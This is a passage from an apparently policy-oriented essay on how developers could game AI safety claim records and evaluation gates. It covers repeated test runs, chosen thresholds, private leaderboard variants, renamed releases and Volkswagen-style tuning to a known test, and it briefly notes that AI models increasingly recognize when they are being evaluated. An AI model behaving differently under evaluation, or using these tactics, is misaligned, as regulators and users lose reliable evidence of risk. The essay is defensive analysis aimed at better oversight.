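A developer could also test a version that customers never get. In 2025 Meta entered Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, using a version it had customized to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organizers wrote that Meta should have made the customization clearer and that they were adding the public version. Similarly, Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, draw on media and industry accounts to describe European carmakers removing side mirrors, taping over seams and over-inflating tires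 before official fuel tests.

Software can catch some of this by comparing the tested model's hash and tools with those of the product on sale. Testing a wider scope than the product needs would give more protection. For misuse risks, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators a model without safety training and letting them fine-tune it, while the public gets only monitored access. If the model is harmless in those tests, the developer has much less to gain from a narrow scope. But many capable models would fail, and their developers would then need a separate claim about safeguards, whose scope could also be too narrow.

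Thresholds are even easier to adjust. Suppose private trials suggest that about 2% of attempts on network B succeed. With a 2% limit, the model would pass an official test of 500 attempts only 2.8% of the time. If the developer registers a 4% limit instead, the model can succeed up to 12 times and still pass, which would happen about 79% of the time. The developer would still have set the limit before the official test, as the schema requires.

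It is hard to know how common this is, because few AI evaluators publish a numeric threshold. Outcome switching in medicine suggests that the temptation is real. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define the metrics and criteria, not only check the ones a company has picked. A regulator could also derive the threshold from the risk it is willing to accept. If five attempts per user should carry at most a 5% risk of a break-in, the limit per attempt is 1%. But a developer that can't raise the limit can still make network B harder to enter, so whoever sets the threshold also needs to control the test.

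### Falsifiers and gates

Model X's first falsifier is an outside test whose lower bound is above 2%. Outsiders can run that test only if the developer lets them use network B, so the developer can prevent the falsifier from occurring by refusing access. This is a realistic worry, since Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

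A falsifier can also be possible to observe but very unlikely to appear even if the claim is false. If the developer allows outsiders only 100 attempts, they need at least 6 successes to contradict the 2% claim. If the model's true rate is 3%, a test of that size would contradict the claim about 8% of the time, compared with 43% for a test of 500 attempts. The record should therefore state who can observe each falsifier and what access they have. For numerical falsifiers, it should also give the chance of observing one if the claim were false by a stated margin. Software could then reject any falsifier for which that chance is too low.

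That calculation doesn't work for Model X's other falsifier, a repeatable way around the misuse filter, because the chance of finding one depends on how hard people look. Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbors for good-faith safety research. These would at least let more people look without fear of a lawsuit.

A gate's exceptions are likely to be its weak point. US law bans defeat devices, which Muncrief, German and Schultz (2016) describe as devices that make a car's emission controls less effective in normal driving, unless one of a list of exceptions applies. A manufacturer can therefore argue about whether a setting fits an exception instead of about how much the car pollutes. An AI gate might have reasonable-sounding exceptions for emergencies, trusted customers or short trials, but a manager could renew a 30-day trial twelve times and so allow a year of ordinary use.

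Srivastava's rule that each exception needs a named approver and an expiry date helps with this. A regulator could also limit renewals and publish how many exceptions each company uses. But exceptions shouldn't be too hard to get, because a manager who can't override a gate may pressure the testers to report a better result, which would be worse than an openly recorded override.

### Running the test until it passes

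Model X passes a run if it has at most 4 successes in 500 attempts. A model with a true success rate of exactly 2% would pass a single run about 2.8% of the time. The best of ten independent runs would pass about 25% of the time (1 − 0.972^10), and the best of 25 would pass slightly more than half the time.

| True success rate | One run passes | Best of 10 passes | Best of 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
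| 2.0% | 2.8% | 25% | 76% |
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 22% |
| 3.0% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 3.7% |

Repeating an evaluation helps borderline models most. A much worse model would need hundreds of runs to pass, though a developer with automated testing might be able to do that many.

A developer could run a test several times and publish only the run it prefers, and a timestamp on that run wouldn't reveal the others. Suppose the developer registers its 2% limit on September 1, runs the test on each of the next ten days and publishes only the seventh run. The limit is older than the run, the log matches its hash, the signature is valid and the arithmetic is correct, just as they would be if the developer had run the test only once. To tell the two cases apart, a reader needs the other nine results. Registering each run separately doesn't help either, because the developer could collect ten private timestamps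 and reveal only one.

If the developer logs all ten runs, an auditor can correct for the repeated runs in two ways. The auditor can pool the data and require 83 or fewer successes in 5,000 attempts. A model with a true rate of 2% would meet that mark about 4% of the time. Or the auditor can accept the best run but lower its pass mark from 4 successes to 2, which reduces the chance that at least one of the ten runs passes to about 2.6%.

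To make the log complete, an outside party could issue the keys that start network B, with a new key for each run. The developer would then have to report a result or an explanation for every key. Some explanations are legitimate, such as a crashed server or a bug in the scorer, but developers are more likely to notice a bug when they dislike the result. Someone who hasn't seen the score should decide whether a run counts.

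The developer could still build its own copy of network B and practice there without a key. It still couldn't choose among official results, so a model with a true rate of 2% would pass its one official run only 2.8% of the time. But the developer could tune the model to this particular network, and a log of official runs would not show this.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence of selective testing in AI comes from Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of its comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected further samples to identify models that companies were testing under anonymous names. In early 2025, before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. Companies could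 see the scores of these variants without having to publish them.

Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the models are identical. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of one model without telling the organizers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different candidates for a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

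LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows. It also notes that the two copies' scores have overlapping confidence intervals. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes only its best score takes advantage of that kind of chance variation.

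LMArena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replies that these numbers depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. It estimates that 50 tests with 3,000 votes produce a gain of about 11 points, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in. A technical critique, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also simulated identical submissions and found an effect about a tenth as large as claimed.

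The effect is larger with fewer votes. The two copies had margins of error of about 20 points, so the best of ten such copies would score roughly 15 points too high on average. If the variants differ in quality, the developer can gain more, but part of that gain is real because the developer has found a better model. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help people find better models. The Llama 4 case raises the question of whether the chosen model is better for users or only better at winning votes.

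Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena depends on the cooperation of the companies it ranks. It reports testing nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

The organizers also said they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Willison found this disappointing because companies could still test dozens of models and quietly drop the ones with poor scores. This seems to be the most important point for claim records, and it holds even if the average gain is small, because readers who see one score can't tell whether it came from one attempt or 27.

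Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard permanently publish every score and cap private testing at, for example, three variants at a time. LMArena (2025) chose a milder remedy. In May 2025, it began marking the scores of models from companies that had tested more than 10 variants in parallel as provisional until the models received 2,000 fresh votes. Under Arena's policy in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, any model that a company first tested anonymously has a preliminary score until it receives enough new votes. Companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately.

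Retesting on fresh data is a good way to catch lucky scores, and it would work for Model X. Suppose the developer publishes the best of ten private runs and an auditor then does one new run of 500 attempts. A model with a true rate of 2% would pass both stages about 0.7% of the time, compared with 25% without the auditor's run. But the auditor's run should be larger than the developer's, because a good model with a true rate of 0.8% would pass it about 94% of the time with 1,000 attempts, compared with 63% with 500.

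### New versions and missing claims

Each new release of Model X needs a new record, so the developer can hide a bad test result by issuing a new release. If an outside test contradicts the claim about release 3, the developer can make a small change, call the new version release 3.1 and file a record that doesn't include the test. A customer who looks up release 3.1 won't see the earlier failure.

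A claim record could mislead by leaving out earlier results, as a recent case shows, although there is no sign that anyone was gaming the test. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant of the model, with its external biological filters off, rarely refused requests in one misuse test. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. This is how outside testing should work, and SecureBio published the whole sequence. But a regulator who saw a record of only the final variant would see a perfect score and have no reason to ask whether the fix works on requests outside that test.

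If a claim about an earlier version of a model has been contradicted, the new version's record should link to that claim and explain what changed. The auditor should retest with new questions as well as the old ones. Deciding which models count as versions of the same product is harder, because a developer can give a slightly modified model a new name or keep an old name for a model that is almost entirely new. A regulator could require developers to declare which earlier model each release started from, but it would need access to training records to check these declarations.

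Developers can also avoid filing a claim at all. The 27 private variants came to light only because outsiders noticed them on a public website, and a company's internal tests leave no such trace. A regulator's list of required claims would expose a missing record at release, but it wouldn't help with a danger that nobody has thought of, or with a developer that finds a new danger in private and keeps quiet. In the last case, protecting employees who report such findings would probably help more than any change to the schema.

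### Products tuned to a known test

In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the people involved realized they couldn't both meet the limits and attract enough buyers, so they decided to cheat. They installed software that recognized the published driving cycles of the official test. The cars met the limits during the test, but on the road the software cut back the emission controls, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, beginning with the 2009 model year.

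A claim record for one of these cars would have passed every automated check, and a signed attestation of the test would have been accurate, because the laboratory measurements were real. The cheating came to light because outside researchers at West Virginia University tested cars on the road. Their results, published in March 2014, differed sharply from those in the laboratory. Volkswagen employees then spent more than 18 months giving regulators innocent technical explanations.

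The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused Volkswagen in September 2015. A week later the agency added screening for defeat devices to its routine checks, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In the letter *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, Bunker (2015) told manufacturers to expect tests under normal driving conditions in addition to the standard cycles, and reminded them that they must supply production cars on request.

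Carmakers can also exploit a known test without such software. Reynaert and Sallee compared official European fuel ratings with fuel purchases by more than 250,000 Dutch drivers over twelve years. For cars built before 2007, the gap between fuel use in the laboratory and on the road was small and fairly stable. Governments then began tying taxes and emission limits to the ratings, and by the 2014 model year the average gap was above 50%. About 65% of the improvement measured since the rules began was false. The drivers mostly had company cars, so they weren't typical, but the gap grew similarly for all the manufacturers.

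In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, car buyers were better off even when the ratings misled them, because gaming made it cheaper for manufacturers to comply and kept prices down. The harm fell on everyone affected by the extra carbon emissions. AI customers may be in the same position, since they get a cheaper or more capable model while other people bear much of the risk. A regulator therefore shouldn't rely on them to complain.

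AI models increasingly show signs of recognizing evaluations, according to OpenAI's November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra system card, which Mowshowitz quotes. Auditors should therefore run some tests on the released product, in conditions close to ordinary use, much as the EPA can test production cars. They can't do this for every claim, because some tests require the developer to turn safeguards off and others would be too dangerous to run on a public service.

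### Writing for software

Developers could also reword a record to suit the software that reads it. Companies that file with US regulators have had good reason to try this, because machine downloads of their annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used past batch downloads to estimate how much software would read each company's filings, then studied how companies responded. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that a one standard deviation rise in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.24 standard deviation rise in how easily software could process the filing. Other downloads had no meaningful link with machine readability. More readable filings are a benefit,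 because clearer tables and cleaner files help honest readers too.

Companies also changed their tone. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that sound negative in financial documents, and it became standard in automated analysis. Only after its publication did companies that expected many machine readers avoid the listed words, and they didn't do the same for an older Harvard list that human readers had known for years. A general fashion for cheerful writing would probably have reduced the use of words from both lists. The shift was also stronger among companies that needed outside financing or faced less risk of lawsuits, which is consistent with companies weighing costs and benefits.

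The study doesn't show that the companies lied or that investors lost money. A company can avoid a negative word and still report the same loss. In AI claim records, the lesson applies mostly to prose fields, such as assumptions. If a regulator's software flags the word "untested", developers will soon write "subject to ongoing validation" instead. A gate should therefore depend on numbers and fixed choices, and people should read at least a sample of the prose. Developers can also game fixed choices by selecting "not applicable" when the honest answer is "not done".

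### Whether structure makes gaming worse

Critics of structured records can cite much of this evidence. Goodhart's law is commonly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The European fuel test had been in use for about a decade before governments tied carbon rules to it, and the large gap appeared only afterward. Reynaert and Sallee also calculate that such a rule roughly triples the benefit of gaming for a single company whose competitors stay honest. Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". A precise schema gives developers a list of boxes to fill in, and reviewers may feel they have finished once every box has an entry.

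Supporters reply that structure makes gaming visible, and there is good support for this too. Reynaert and Sallee could measure the gap because every car had an official number to compare with its actual fuel use. They could not have refuted a vague statement that a car was "efficient". Prose can also be gamed, as the companies that changed their vocabulary show.

But in each of these cases, exposing the gaming also required data from outside the official record. Reynaert and Sallee used fuel purchases, the West Virginia researchers used road tests, and Singh and colleagues collected their own sample of comparisons. Structure seems to help when someone independent can measure the same thing another way. Otherwise, the critics are probably right, because developers would have a clear target and outsiders couldn't tell that they were gaming the record. A regulator with little money for testing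 should therefore start with a few claims it can check, rather than require a long record for every model.

Developers have a much stronger reason to game a record that can block a product worth billions of dollars than one that only informs readers. Regulators could establish a baseline by collecting records for a few months before using them to decide which products can be released. If scores suddenly improved once that requirement took effect, but independent tests showed no change, regulators would have the same kind of evidence of gaming that Reynaert and Sallee found.

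### Hidden tests, retests and penalties

A developer can't tune its model to questions the developer has never seen. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old software flaws might have affected GPT-6 Astra's benchmark results, so it built another test from flaws found in the previous three months. A change log entry in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also clarifies which alignment tests OpenAI built after training. Such tests reduce the chance that a model trained on the answers. But OpenAI wrote the new software test itself, so the developer had still seen the questions. A gate would need questions that an outside party writes and keeps hidden from the developer.

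Secrecy also prevents critics from finding mistakes in a test. Anyone can find the faulty gender column in the German credit data by reading its documentation, but outsiders can't check a hidden dataset this way. Whoever holds the test should publish questions after retiring them, unless they are dangerous, and let a second team inspect the current ones. New questions make scores harder to compare over time, because a lower success rate may mean only that the new test is harder. Including some old questions in each new test would help, but developers could prepare for those.

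With random retests, a regulator doesn't have to test every release. Suppose it picks one release in five and makes 2,000 new attempts. If the true rate is 3%, the result will contradict the 2% claim about 87% of the time, so the developer has about a 17% chance of getting caught on each release. Over five such releases, the chance rises to about 61%. The regulator should choose after the developer has filed the record, and should test the product on sale rather than a copy the developer prepares for the test.

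By simple expected value, if the chance of being caught is 17%, a fine has to be almost six times the gain from cheating to deter it. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would have an expected cost of about $170,000, far less than a company could earn by releasing a model a month early. Volkswagen's 2017 penalties and two earlier settlements came to about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 per car, but the threat of penalties had not stopped the company from cheating for years, perhaps because those involved didn't expect to be caught. More frequent testing may therefore do more good than larger fines.

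If a failed test leads to a fine, developers will run fewer tests or look less hard for dangerous abilities. Regulators would do better to let developers report failures without a fine and to penalize them for hiding runs or submitting the wrong model. A developer that hides a run could lose the right to conduct its own official tests, a penalty that would take effect much sooner than one that required a court case.

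People will still have to judge whether a scope is too narrow or an exception has become routine, and they need independence as well as expertise. Carmakers funded the European fuel tests, even though third-party laboratories conducted them. Brundage and colleagues propose protections including disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. They also suggest a nonprofit body to supervise the auditors. A regulator could go further and assign auditors, who would be paid from a common fund. However, few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for the developers.

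Reviewers also miss things and suffer from confirmation bias, so they need practice spotting these moves. Before adopting a schema, a regulator could hire a small team to try to get a model it knows is unsafe through the gate using only accurate entries. Each success would reveal a rule to change before developers had a reason to exploit it. The team would need to repeat the exercise whenever the schema changed, since a new field or exception could create another loophole.
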